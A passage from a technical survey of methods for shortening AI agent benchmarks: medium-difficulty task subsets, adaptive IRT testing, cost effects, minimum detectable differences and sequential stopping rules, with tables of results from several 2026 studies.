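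The formula for the shared error should also apply to agent benchmarks, as long as agents tend to pass the same tasks. Ling and colleagues studied ten such benchmarks. Random samples of a fifth of the tasks had an average error of 3.7 points on these, compared with 2.1 on text benchmarks. BestRand reduced the errors to 3.1 and 1.7. An auditor therefore can't expect the same percentage of tasks to give the same precision on agent benchmarks as on text benchmarks. The survey also finds no compression ratio that is safe for every benchmark. The number of tasks needed also depends on how small a difference the auditor needs to detect.

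AIPW should remain safe for agents but will probably help less. For example, if an auditor runs 25 tasks from a 50-task benchmark and the correlation is 0.5, AIPW could reduce the error by at most 9%. Even that would be hard to achieve when fitting a separate regression to only 25 results.

The advantage of adaptive choice needs to be tested separately on agent benchmarks. ATLAS could choose among thousands of questions and had thousands of models for calibration. An agent benchmark with 50 tasks may contain only a few that suit a given agent, and discriminations estimated from a few dozen agents are much less reliable. In ATLAS, two models shared only 11% to 23% of their questions on average, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. A small benchmark can't keep the overlap that low. If each agent took 25 of 50 tasks, two agents would share at least half of their tasks on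 average, even if the tasks were chosen at random.

Question benchmarks also can't show how a change of scaffold affects the estimates. Bowyer and colleagues found that new model families do little harm, but the models they studied all answered the same questions in the same way. With agents, a new scaffold can change which tasks are difficult. Holding out entire scaffolds from the calibration set would test how much this matters.

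Agent evaluations also differ in that evaluators often run an agent several times on each task, while the main studies use one result per question. On four programming benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues chose questions based on single attempts and used them to predict pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Their selection method did well with 5% of the questions, but with 10% or 15% it did clearly worse than combining representative questions with regression. A problem that is moderately hard to solve in one attempt can be easy to solve in 64, so tasks that are useful for measuring an agent's usual performance may be of little use for measuring what it can do with many attempts.

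Auditors can check the most important of these risks without running any new agents. They can calibrate the short test on the weaker agents in their response matrix, apply it to the recorded results of the strongest ones, and compare the estimates with the known full scores. They should run the same check on a random sample of the same number of questions, because a short test that is no more accurate than the random sample on the strongest past agents is unlikely to be more accurate on the next one.

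## Tests of short and adaptive evaluation on agents

Most studies of shorter benchmarks for agents date from 2026, and nearly all replay recorded results. Researchers start from a response matrix in which every agent has attempted every task, hide most of one agent's results, and check how well a short test recovers them. A replay costs almost nothing and gives an exact full score for comparison, but it can't reveal problems that arise in a live evaluation, such as unexpected costs or delays between tasks.

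Researchers have tested fixed subsets on agents more often than adaptive ones. Adaptive tests have produced some of the most accurate estimates, but one did worse than random sampling at small sizes, and simple fixed subsets often came close to the best results.

### Keeping tasks of medium difficulty

Ndzomga tested a rule that keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, which an evaluator could apply in a spreadsheet. Under the Rasch model, each of these tasks gives at least 84% of the maximum information about an average agent. The rule is not adaptive, because every new agent runs all of the selected tasks, regardless of its ability.

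The data came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents in 23 scaffolds, and from seven benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each with 13 to 38 agents and two scaffolds. Ndzomga never used an agent's own results to select its tasks. In one test, Ndzomga held out all agents with a particular scaffold. In another, Ndzomga went through the agents by date and selected the tasks for each new agent using only the results of earlier ones.

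The table shows Spearman rank correlations with the full benchmark. The random samples contained as many tasks as the rule kept. The last three columns cover all the tests.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Reduction | New scaffold | Later agents | Rule, average | Random, average | Random, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 56% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
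| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 50% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50-task version) | 21 of 50 | 58% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 70% | – | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | 44% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| CoreBench Hard | 15 of 45 | 67% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 68% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

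The rankings held up well under both kinds of change. The rule's main advantage over random sampling was avoiding very bad samples. On the first four benchmarks in the table, its lead over the average random sample was smaller than the typical difference between random samples. Part of each correlation is automatic because the kept tasks also count toward the full score, and on TAU-bench they make up more than half of it.

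Predictions of the full score were much less reliable. Ndzomga measured them with R², the share of the variation in full scores that the predictions account for. The best selection method for each benchmark reached an average R² of 0.90 when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time. The average fell to 0.65 with a new scaffold and to 0.54 when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents, although the rank correlation in that last test was still 0.90. On Online Mind2Web with a new scaffold, R² was negative, so predicting the same average score for every agent would have worked better.

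Ndzomga suggests that a new scaffold shifts or stretches the scores of most models in a similar way. This would make score predictions inaccurate but leave the models' ranking intact. The explanation is plausible for scaffolds that work about equally well with any model, but less so for a scaffold designed around one model.

The rule failed on SciCode, where agents fail most tasks and only four of the 65 were in the 30–70% range. The rank correlation on those four tasks averaged 0.74. If fewer than a tenth of the tasks qualify, Ndzomga recommends widening the range to 25–75% and then, if necessary, to 15–85%, but considers the rule inappropriate for SciCode. An evaluator also needs five to ten full runs before the rule is usable, and about 15 before the selection is stable.

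The test on later agents was fairly easy, because Terminal-Bench gained its 51 new agents in only three and a half months and Ndzomga updated the task selection after each one. An auditor who selected tasks once and used them for a year would face a larger shift. Ndzomga advises against using the rule for claims about absolute capability and recommends a new full run after a large jump in agents' abilities.

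### What the skipped tasks cost

Ndzomga's savings calculation assumed that cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, checked this against the leaderboard's token logs. Agents spend more on the tasks they fail, and across 34 runs of the short SWE-bench Verified, tasks in the 30–70% range cost an average of $2.59 each, while harder tasks cost $4.38.

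The 27 tasks in the range were 56% of the benchmark but only about 44% of its cost, which saves the evaluator money. The lower cost is a problem if the evaluator also wants to know what the agent would cost in regular use, because extrapolating from the medium tasks underestimated the cost of the full benchmark by 20.4%. A separate random sample, used only to measure cost, removed nearly all of this error on SWE-bench.

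Srinivasan and Menzies also found that 40% of the pairs of runs were statistically indistinguishable on the 48 SWE-bench tasks that all 34 runs shared. Even in the best case, two runs had to differ by six tasks, or 12.5 percentage points, to be distinguished. A short test that reproduces the full ranking with a correlation of 0.92 is therefore partly reproducing differences that may be due to chance.

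They then changed the goal from ranking every agent to choosing one. Their best method, successive halving, adapts in a different way, by giving all agents a few tasks, dropping the weaker half, and spending the remaining money on the others. They aimed to pick, in 80% of cases, an affordable agent statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one. On SWE-bench, this cost $354 with successive halving, $655 with a version of Ndzomga's rule, and $756 with random tasks. Running everything cost $5,400.

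These figures assume that the evaluator knows each task's cost in advance. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on only four of seven benchmarks. The method works by eliminating candidates, so it suits a company choosing among many products but not an auditor who has to evaluate one particular agent.

### Subsets of a tenth of the tasks

Other researchers have cut benchmarks much further than Ndzomga did. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* reports results for four versions of SWE-bench with 14 to 70 agents each. Its IRT model is trained on earlier agents' passes and failures and on summaries of what they did on each task. With a fixed 10% of the tasks, the average error in the estimated full score was 4.1 points and the Spearman correlation was 0.97. The model was more accurate than every other IRT method tested, including one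 in which a language model picks tasks adaptively.

The comparison did not include random sampling. A rough calculation suggests that random samples of the same sizes would misestimate scores by 4 to 5 points on average across the four benchmarks, if agents pass between 20% and 80% of the tasks. The method may therefore estimate scores little better than random sampling would.

In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their method of choosing tasks with random sampling. They wanted to give developers a quick way to check whether a change had made an agent worse. Their data were 58 runs with 31,779 trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. They grouped the tasks by their results in a recent full run, so that the subset had the right mix of passes and failures,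 and took the tasks with the most typical trajectories from each group.

Running a tenth of the tasks kept the median error below 5 points and used about a tenth of the tokens. Most of the improvement came from the simple part of the method, grouping tasks by past results and then drawing at random. This cut the median error by 31% to 51% compared with plain random sampling. Choosing typical trajectories reduced the average error by only another 3% to 11%, but it also protected against unlucky draws. With the best random method, the largest error on a single run was up to 14 points for a typical draw and up to 35 points for the worst one.

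Some benchmarks can shrink much further than others. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They looked for the smallest subset of tasks that kept the rank correlation at 0.95 or higher for agents not used to select the subset.

| Benchmark | Tasks needed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 50 of 295 | 83% |
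| CUA-World | 26 of 143 | 82% |
| MyPCBench | 38 of 184 | 79% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 52 of 63 | 17% |

A shorter test would be most useful for OSWorld 2.0, the one benchmark that hardly shrank. It has few tasks, and they are long. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra took about 15 minutes and cost $7.39 per task, so dropping 11 tasks would save about $80 out of $466.

### Adaptive choice on SWE-bench Verified

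Ge and colleagues ran the adaptive loop on the full SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 tasks. They held out 30 combinations of a language model and a scaffold. Each model and each scaffold also appeared in other combinations, so the researchers could add the model's ability and the scaffold's contribution to get a starting estimate. They compared three procedures:

- random tasks, with a starting estimate that carried almost no weight
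- the most informative tasks, with the same weak starting estimate
- the most informative tasks, with the informed starting estimate

Before the agent had attempted any tasks, the informed estimate differed from its ability on the full benchmark by 0.79 logits on average. Random selection took about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about one logit, which is the precision that four Rasch tasks would provide if their difficulty exactly matched the agent's ability.

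The informed start therefore helps most when the test is very short. By about 40 tasks, all three procedures had roughly the same error, including the one that picked tasks at random. An evaluator who can run 40 of the 500 tasks would gain little from choosing them adaptively in this setting.

Ge and colleagues measured errors in ability but did not convert them into full scores. Under the Rasch model, an error of 0.79 logits can change the estimated score by up to about 20 points, so the starting estimate alone is too rough for most purposes. They also did not compare against a well-chosen fixed subset. For a newly trained model, an auditor would have to guess the starting estimate, for example from the predecessor's ability.

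### A production agent tested 574 times

The most detailed comparison is by She and Lin, who studied a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers change the agent constantly and test it on 519 questions. Each run takes about three hours. The study used 574 runs from 52 days, the first 287 for calibration and the next 287 for testing each method.

They compared random samples, three kinds of fixed subset and two kinds of adaptive test. The first kind of fixed subset covers the range of difficulty evenly. To build it, the evaluator sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into as many groups as the short test will have questions, and takes the middle question from each group. The second uses questions that represent groups with similar past results. The third uses questions that represent groups with similar IRT parameters, and it was less accurate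 than the subset chosen by difficulty at every length in the table below. The table gives the average error in estimating the full score, in percentage points.

| Questions | Random sample | Fixed, by difficulty | Fixed, by past results | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 2.77 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.46 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
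| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 2.12 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

With 50 questions, the adaptive test with one ability was much worse than random sampling. Its rank correlation was also lower, at 0.70 compared with 0.84. One likely reason is that the Rasch model then predicts 469 of the 519 results, or 90% of the score, so any consistent error in its predictions carries over to the score.

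As the test gets longer, observed results replace more of the predictions. With 200 or more questions, the one-ability test was the most accurate of the study's main methods, though at 200 it beat the fixed subset by only 0.03 points.

The adaptive test improved considerably when it allowed for several abilities, and was then more accurate than random sampling at every length. It needed 150 questions for an error of about 1.4 points, a quarter fewer than the 200 needed with a fixed subset chosen by difficulty. A random sample needed slightly more than 250. At 50 questions, the subset based on past results was just as accurate as the adaptive test.

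She and Lin also tried caching, which skips questions whose results were stable over the past week and assumes those results have not changed. It was the least accurate method, with an error of 1.54 points when the agent ran 69% of the questions, compared with 0.60 points for the one-ability adaptive test at 67%. Another drawback for an auditor is that caching assumes the new version of the agent behaves like the old one.

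### Why the team deployed fixed subsets

The team deployed the subsets chosen by difficulty, although this was not its most accurate method. The subsets contain 100, 200, 300 or 400 questions, and developers choose a size according to the precision they need. The evaluation system runs questions in parallel, whereas an adaptive test has to wait for results and store the state of each run. A fixed list also lets developers know the workload in advance. Because every version of the agent answers the same questions, they can see which questions a change has caused it to fail.

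An auditor comparing successive versions of a model would also benefit from giving each version the same tasks. If two versions took different tasks and the estimated score fell, the auditor could not point to particular tasks that the older version passed and the newer one failed.

The fixed subsets also worked for other agents. She and Lin applied them without recalibration to 299 runs from five agent families with different scaffolds, tools and models. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, close to the 1.40 for the original agent and below the 1.86 for random samples. But with 50 questions, the subset was less accurate than random sampling for two of the five families. In another family, the 200-question subset had a lower score error than random sampling but a worse rank correlation, 0.51 compared with 0.62.

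Calibration needed surprisingly little data. With 200 questions, a subset based on a single day's 14 runs had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as one based on all four weeks of runs. Dividing questions by difficulty requires only a rough ordering, so errors in individual difficulty estimates do little harm. She and Lin did not repeat either check with the adaptive tests, which depend much more on exact parameters.

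The setting favored all the methods that use past results, because nearly every run in the calibration data came from a recent version of the same agent. An auditor with access to a model throughout its training might have similar data, but one who sees only the finished model would not.

### Choosing tasks without any past results

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, adapted methods from software testing to tasks without past results, such as those an auditor has just written. These "black-box" methods use only information about the tasks, such as their description, type or code repository. The researchers tested 14 such methods, including random sampling, on ten benchmarks with 12 to 101 agents each. For comparison, they also tested a version of Ndzomga's rule that uses other agents' results.

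The goals were to estimate the full score and to find as many failures as possible. Developers want to find failures so they can see what goes wrong and fix it.

The best method for estimating scores was category partition. It sorted tasks into categories by features such as repository, length and whether the description included an error message, and took one task from each category in turn. To find failures, the researchers had a language model grade the difficulty of each task on five factors and ran the hardest tasks first. Round robin grouped tasks with similar descriptions and took tasks from each group in turn.

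The table shows medians for 13 agents that each ran 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The full benchmark cost about $225. The last column is the cost divided by the number of failures.

| Method | Cost | Error in full score | Failures found | Cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | $45 | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $1.64 |
| Category partition | $47 | 1.8 points | 29.0 | $1.62 |
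| Round robin | $57 | 14.0 points | 40.7 | $1.40 |
| Tasks nearest a 50% pass rate | $63 | 12.6 points | 39.8 | $1.58 |
| Hardest tasks, graded by a language model | $80 | 25.8 points | 53.0 | $1.51 |

Running the hardest tasks first found almost twice as many failures as random sampling. But those tasks were more expensive, so the cost per failure found fell by only about 8%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, that cost actually rose, from about $1.95 to $2.35. The method is more attractive when people have to review each run and their time is the main constraint. Grading the tasks by difficulty costs only about $45 for all ten benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 5, and evaluators can reuse the grades for every later agent.

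A subset of mostly hard tasks underestimates the full benchmark score unless the evaluator corrects for difficulty. Asgari and colleagues reported uncorrected pass rates, which also explains the poor results from selecting tasks with pass rates near 50%. Agents pass nearly three quarters of SWE-bench Verified, so tasks that half the agents fail are harder than average. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents fail most tasks, this rule selects tasks that are easier than average, and the median error was 31 points. Ndzomga designed the rule for ranking agents and advises against reporting the raw score on the selected tasks.

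The rule also did worst overall at finding failures when Asgari and colleagues compared it with random sampling and the methods adapted from software testing. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rule found four failures in nine tasks, while a random sample found seven.

Category partition had a lower median error than random sampling on seven of the ten benchmarks. It was worse on the other three, including USACO, where its error was 13.8 points compared with 4.2 for random sampling. All agents on a benchmark take the same subset, so their errors are not independent. Because there are only ten subsets and two of the benchmarks overlap, the evidence that category partition beats random sampling is weaker than it would seem from the large number of agents.

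### What the studies saved and left untested

All of these methods reduce the number of tasks. An evaluator could combine them with *EarlyEval* (2026), which stops a run once its outcome is unlikely to change. *PACE* (2026) avoids agent runs altogether and predicts the results from selected questions in cheaper benchmarks.

| Study and method | Saved | Preserved | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndzomga: tasks of medium difficulty | 44–70% of tasks | Rankings, with correlations of about 0.90 or higher | Adaptive choice; one selection kept for a long time |
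| Srinivasan and Menzies: successive halving | 93% of cost on SWE-bench | In 80% of cases, the choice of a competitive agent | Live runs; evaluating a single agent |
| *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*: fixed subset with IRT | 90% of tasks | Scores within 4.1 points on average; rankings | Comparison with random sampling |
| Ayyad and colleagues: typical trajectories | About 90% of tokens | Scores, with a median error below 5 points | Adaptive choice |
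| Aggarwal and colleagues: representative subset | 17–83% of tasks | Rankings, with correlations of at least 0.95 | Adaptive choice |
| Ge and colleagues: adaptive test with informed start | About ten tasks at the start; nothing by 40 tasks | Ability estimates | New models or scaffolds; full scores; fixed subsets |
| She and Lin: adaptive test with several abilities | 61% of questions | Scores within 1.03 points on average; rankings | Other agents; short calibration periods; pass thresholds |
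| She and Lin: fixed subset by difficulty | 61% of questions | Scores within 1.40 points on average; rankings | Pass thresholds; detecting that an agent got worse |
| Asgari and colleagues: category partition | 80% of tasks | Scores, with median errors of 1.7 to 13.8 points | Rankings; adaptive choice |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable because the benchmarks started at different sizes. Cutting a 500-task benchmark by 90% leaves 50 tasks, as many as were in the short version of SWE-bench Verified that Ndzomga started from. Cutting that version by 58% left only 21. The number of tasks that remain is a better guide to precision than the percentage removed.

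On small benchmarks, the full score is also an unreliable standard for judging a short test, because an agent's score varies between runs. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A short test that comes within a point of the score from a single full run is therefore partly matching random variation in that run.

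There is less evidence for adaptive testing of agents than for fixed subsets. Ge and colleagues tested it on one coding benchmark with models and scaffolds they already had data on, and She and Lin tested it on many versions of one agent. Neither study shows how an adaptive test performs on an agent from a different developer with a new scaffold, which is the usual case for an outside auditor. Fixed subsets have worked in similar cases, with new scaffolds in Ndzomga's experiments and with other agent families in She and Lin's.

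None of the studies in the table deliberately calibrated on weak agents and then tested much stronger ones, as Zhang et al. and Bowyer et al. did with question benchmarks. The tests on later agents come closest, but most of those agents were only slightly better than their predecessors. The advice to discard the hardest tasks comes from data in which almost no agent could do them, so it may not hold for an agent that can.

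## How much precision a decision needs and when to stop

How short a test can be depends on the decision it supports. Thirty tasks may be enough to show that an agent is far above a threshold, but several hundred may be too few if its score is close to it. The evaluator rarely knows in advance which situation applies, so it makes sense to check the results during the test and stop once they are clear enough. That requires a good estimate of the test's error and a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks.

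### More tasks or more trials

A short test can give the wrong score because its tasks were easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark. It can also be wrong because the agent would have passed different tasks on another attempt. If an evaluator draws T of a benchmark's N tasks at random and runs each one R times, the standard error of the score is approximately

SE = √((1 − T/N) × V₁/T + V₂/(T × R))

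V₁ measures how much the agent's chance of passing varies from task to task. V₂ is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is the agent's chance of passing a given task. Running the whole benchmark removes the first term but not the second.

METR's GPT-5 agent, for example, always passed about a third of the tasks in one group and always failed another third. If it had a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining tasks, V₁ would be 0.167 and V₂ would be 0.083. The table shows the precision that 60 runs would give with a very large pool of such tasks.

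| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 6.5 points |
| 30 | 2 | 8.3 points |
| 20 | 3 | 9.9 points |
| 10 | 6 | 13.4 points |

Running more tasks once each is better than repeating a few, because a new task reduces both kinds of error and a repeat reduces only one. Repeats become worthwhile when a new task costs much more than another run, for example because somebody has to write it. If preparing a task costs c₁ and one run costs c₂, the best number of trials is

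R = √((V₂/V₁) × (c₁/c₂))

With the variances above, two trials per task are optimal only if preparing a task costs eight times as much as running it.

Repeats are also the only way to reduce the error once the auditor has used every task. On a 50-task benchmark with the same variances, a single trial of each task leaves a standard error of 4.1 points, and three trials reduce it to 2.4. Some agents are much more consistent. GPT-6 Astra's standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs on 50 OSWorld tasks corresponds to a V₂ of only 0.016. An auditor can estimate V₂ by repeating a few tasks before committing the rest of the budget. Measuring whether an agent succeeds reliably, or whether it ever succeeds in many attempts, requires repeated trials regardless of V₂.

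When comparing two agents, an evaluator should normally give them the same tasks, so that an unusually easy selection helps both. Suppose two agents each pass half of all tasks, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference is 0.25 per task, compared with 0.5 if each agent took a separate random sample. The shared test therefore needs half as many tasks for the same precision. An adaptive test that gives the agents different tasks has to rely on its difficulty estimates to correct for differences between the two selections.

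### The smallest difference a short test can detect

An evaluator can't tell from an average error or a rank correlation which comparisons to trust. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore proposes the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD), the smallest gap between two models' scores on the full test at which the short test ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. If a test has an MDAD of 5 points, its ranking of two models that are 2 points apart isn't reliable.

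They measured the MDAD of four selection methods and two kinds of random sampling on four question benchmarks, with several hundred models. With 10 questions from MMLU, tinyBenchmarks could reliably rank models 12.5 points apart, while a random sample needed a 20-point gap. The best method at this size was Anchor Points, which groups questions by how similarly past models responded to them and picks one from each group. But even the best method could not reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, or 3.5 on the harder MMLU-Pro.

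Random sampling caught up at around 250 questions on three of the benchmarks and at 200 on GPQA, which has only 448. By then, every method had an MDAD of 2 points or less. Anchor Points was the worst method at 1,000 questions. Nearly half of its groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth contained half of the benchmark, so a few questions had to represent many others.

Models of similar strength are much harder to rank than a mixed leaderboard suggests. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. No method could reliably rank those pairs with 25 questions. With 1,000 questions, most methods could reliably rank models at least 2 points apart (an MDAD of 2), but 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

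Yauney and colleagues did not test agents, but the MDAD for agents can be roughly estimated. If two agents have different results on 30% of tasks, and an evaluator gives both the same 50 random tasks from a large benchmark, the MDAD is about 6.5 points. This allows an error rate of one in five, which is high for an audit. Reducing the error rate to one in twenty would nearly double the required gap, to 13 points. An auditor comparing a model with its immediate predecessor may well face a smaller gap.

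### When partial results settle a comparison

Evaluators sometimes only need to know whether a new agent is better than an old one by some margin. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, studied how early the answer becomes clear by replaying public agent results as if each evaluation had stopped partway. Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, added two more benchmarks and turned the method into a reporting tool. For a chosen margin and share of the tasks, it works as follows:

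1. Check that every group of tasks, such as each code repository, appears roughly in proportion to its size.
2. Calculate the new agent's lead over the old one on the tasks run so far.
3. Draw many new samples from these tasks, allowing repeats, and calculate the lead in each sample.
4. Report that the new agent is better by the margin if at least 95% of the samples agree, or that it isn't if at least 95% agree on that. Otherwise, leave the comparison unresolved.

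A share of the tasks counts as sufficient if the rate of wrong verdicts is at most 5% in each direction and no more than a quarter of the comparisons remain unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed for any lead | For a 5-point lead | For a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 359 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
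| SWE-bench Verified | 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | More than 95% | 55% | 35% |

On the first three benchmarks, 70 to 90 tasks were enough to detect which agent was ahead. The tau-bench result is the least certain because it is based on only four agents. On SWE-bench Verified, wrong verdicts were rare after a quarter of the tasks, but 94% of the comparisons were still unresolved, so the error rate alone would have overstated how well the test worked.

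The very high shares for SWE-bench are partly a result of the method. When Huang relaxed the group requirement by one task per repository, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to detect any lead. The resampling step also treats the tasks as a small sample from an unlimited supply. If one agent led by a single task after all 300 had run, the comparison would still count as unresolved, even though that agent scored higher on the full benchmark. That caution is sensible for a decision about future work, since Srinivasan and Menzies found that chance can explain many of the differences between full runs on SWE-bench.

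Running the cheapest tasks first led to wrong decisions. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 12% of the cost but did not cover the required groups. When a rule required a decision from these tasks, the better agent was wrongly rejected in four of the five comparisons where it led by more than 5 points. Selecting tasks by information per dollar in an adaptive test could lead to the same mistake, so the test needs a similar check that every kind of task is included.

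Huang and Shen also tried limiting time instead of the number of tasks. On Terminal-Bench, 36% of the comparisons were still unresolved after 95% of the total running time. They recommend that evaluators publish the margin, the order of the tasks and the number of unresolved comparisons with any partial result. They average any repeated runs before comparing agents, so their results can't show how much of the remaining uncertainty more trials would remove.

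### Why checking repeatedly causes false alarms

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a single look at the data. If an evaluator checks it after every result and stops as soon as one agent looks better, the risk of finding a false difference grows with each check. Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated this in *AV-AIVAT* using results from poker-playing AI agents, adjusted so that there was no true difference. When the evaluator checked after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th, 61% of the evaluations ended with a false claim of a difference.

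Stopping when the standard error reaches a target is safer, because the width of the interval depends mainly on the number of tasks, not on which agent is ahead. The test still needs a minimum number of tasks, because if an agent passes its first five, the observed variance is zero and a simple formula would give a standard error of zero. For an adaptive test, the standard error must also be realistic, and ATLAS's was not on two question benchmarks.

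*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) tested several stopping rules on 206 models that answer questions about images, using a benchmark of 14,400 questions. Reaching a margin of error of 3 points took about 15% of the questions, 2 points about 30%, and 1.5 points about half. Even 15% is more than 2,000 questions, so these savings depend on having a huge benchmark. The overall score was a simple average over several datasets of different sizes, and the smallest datasets limited its precision. An auditor who averages several agent benchmarks can have the same problem if one of them has only a few dozen tasks.

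Arviv and colleagues used a method from clinical trials that checks results after each batch. The evaluator sets the maximum number of checks in advance and requires stronger evidence at each one than a single test would. With five checks, for example, a difference has to exceed 2.41 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. Across 1,000 pairs of models, those more than 2 points apart usually needed less than 40% of the benchmark, while those less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of it. The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions.

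The method also includes rules for stopping when a score is clearly above or below a threshold, or when a meaningful improvement has become unlikely. In one experiment, abandoning models that were clearly below 60 points and measuring the rest to within 2 points used 30% of the full budget. Checking these rules after each batch of tasks suits agent evaluations, because the evaluator can run a batch's tasks at the same time.

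### The sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that allows a check after every result. The evaluator chooses two possible pass rates, p₀ and a higher rate, p₁, and keeps a running total of how much better p₁ explains the results. The total starts at zero. Each pass adds ln(p₁/p₀), and each failure adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative. For an error rate of 5% in both directions, testing stops in favor of p₁ when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and in favor of p₀ when it reaches −2.94.

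Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an agent's pass rate is 50% or 60% and draws tasks at random from a large pool. Each pass adds 0.182 to a running score and each failure subtracts 0.223. The sequential test could end after as few as 17 straight passes or 14 straight failures. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 265 tasks whatever the true pass rate. The table gives the approximate average length of the sequential test.

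| True pass rate | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 130 |
| 55% | 213 |
| 60% | 132 |
| 70% | 49 |
| 80% | 29 |

At a 60% pass rate, the average test length is the expected total at stopping, 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65, divided by the average gain per task, 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020. At 80%, the average gain is five times as large. Most of the savings therefore come from agents far from the threshold, which are also the easiest to judge.

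If the true rate is between 50% and 60%, either verdict is possible, so the auditor should choose the two rates so that a wrong verdict between them would be acceptable. Individual tests can also take much longer than average, so an auditor with a limited budget needs to set a maximum length and report the result as unresolved if the test reaches it. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 130 tasks, and repeating tasks doesn't make up for the shortage because the repeated results are not independent draws from the task pool.

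An adaptive test can use the same method with two abilities, θ₀ and θ₁, in place of two pass rates. If pᵢ(θ) is the chance that an agent of ability θ passes task i, a pass adds

ln(pᵢ(θ₁)/pᵢ(θ₀))

and a failure adds the corresponding value for 1 − pᵢ. The error rates remain valid when earlier results determine the next task, but only if the difficulties and discriminations are correct. With random draws, the auditor doesn't need any of these estimates.

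### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Auditors may also want to follow a score without choosing two values to compare or a number of checks in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason. Li and colleagues use an approximate version with a margin of error of

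w = σ × √((2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²)) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/α))

where t is the number of results, σ their standard deviation, α the allowed error rate and ρ a constant that determines when the interval is narrowest relative to an ordinary one. After 100 random tasks with a pass rate near 50%, an ordinary interval has a margin of about 10 points. The confidence sequence has a margin of about 15 points, even with ρ tuned for 100 results. An auditor who plans to look only a few times will usually do better with the batch method.

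### Why poker results may not carry over

The AV-AIVAT study combined confidence sequences with a correction for luck and reported a 74-fold saving. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced the correction, which adjusts the result of each poker hand. If a lucky card raises a player's expected winnings from 2 chips to 7, the correction subtracts 5 from that player's result. It also adjusts for luck in the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Good and bad luck average out to zero, so the corrections remove noise without favoring either side.

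Across 15 configurations of poker agents and 71,439 hands, the correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. The number of hands needed to measure average winnings to within one big blind, a standard bet, fell by a median factor of 74. However, the second figure relies on the approximate confidence sequence, which understated the uncertainty in the corrected results. In simulations with no true difference, it wrongly reported one about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

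With a stricter interval, the saving was only a factor of 1.37. That interval must allow for the largest possible win or loss, B, so its margin after t hands is at least 4B × ln(2/α)/t. A margin of one big blind takes at least 2,951 hands when B is 200 big blinds, even if the correction removes all the luck. The same formula would require at least 148 pass-or-fail tasks for a margin of 5 percentage points.

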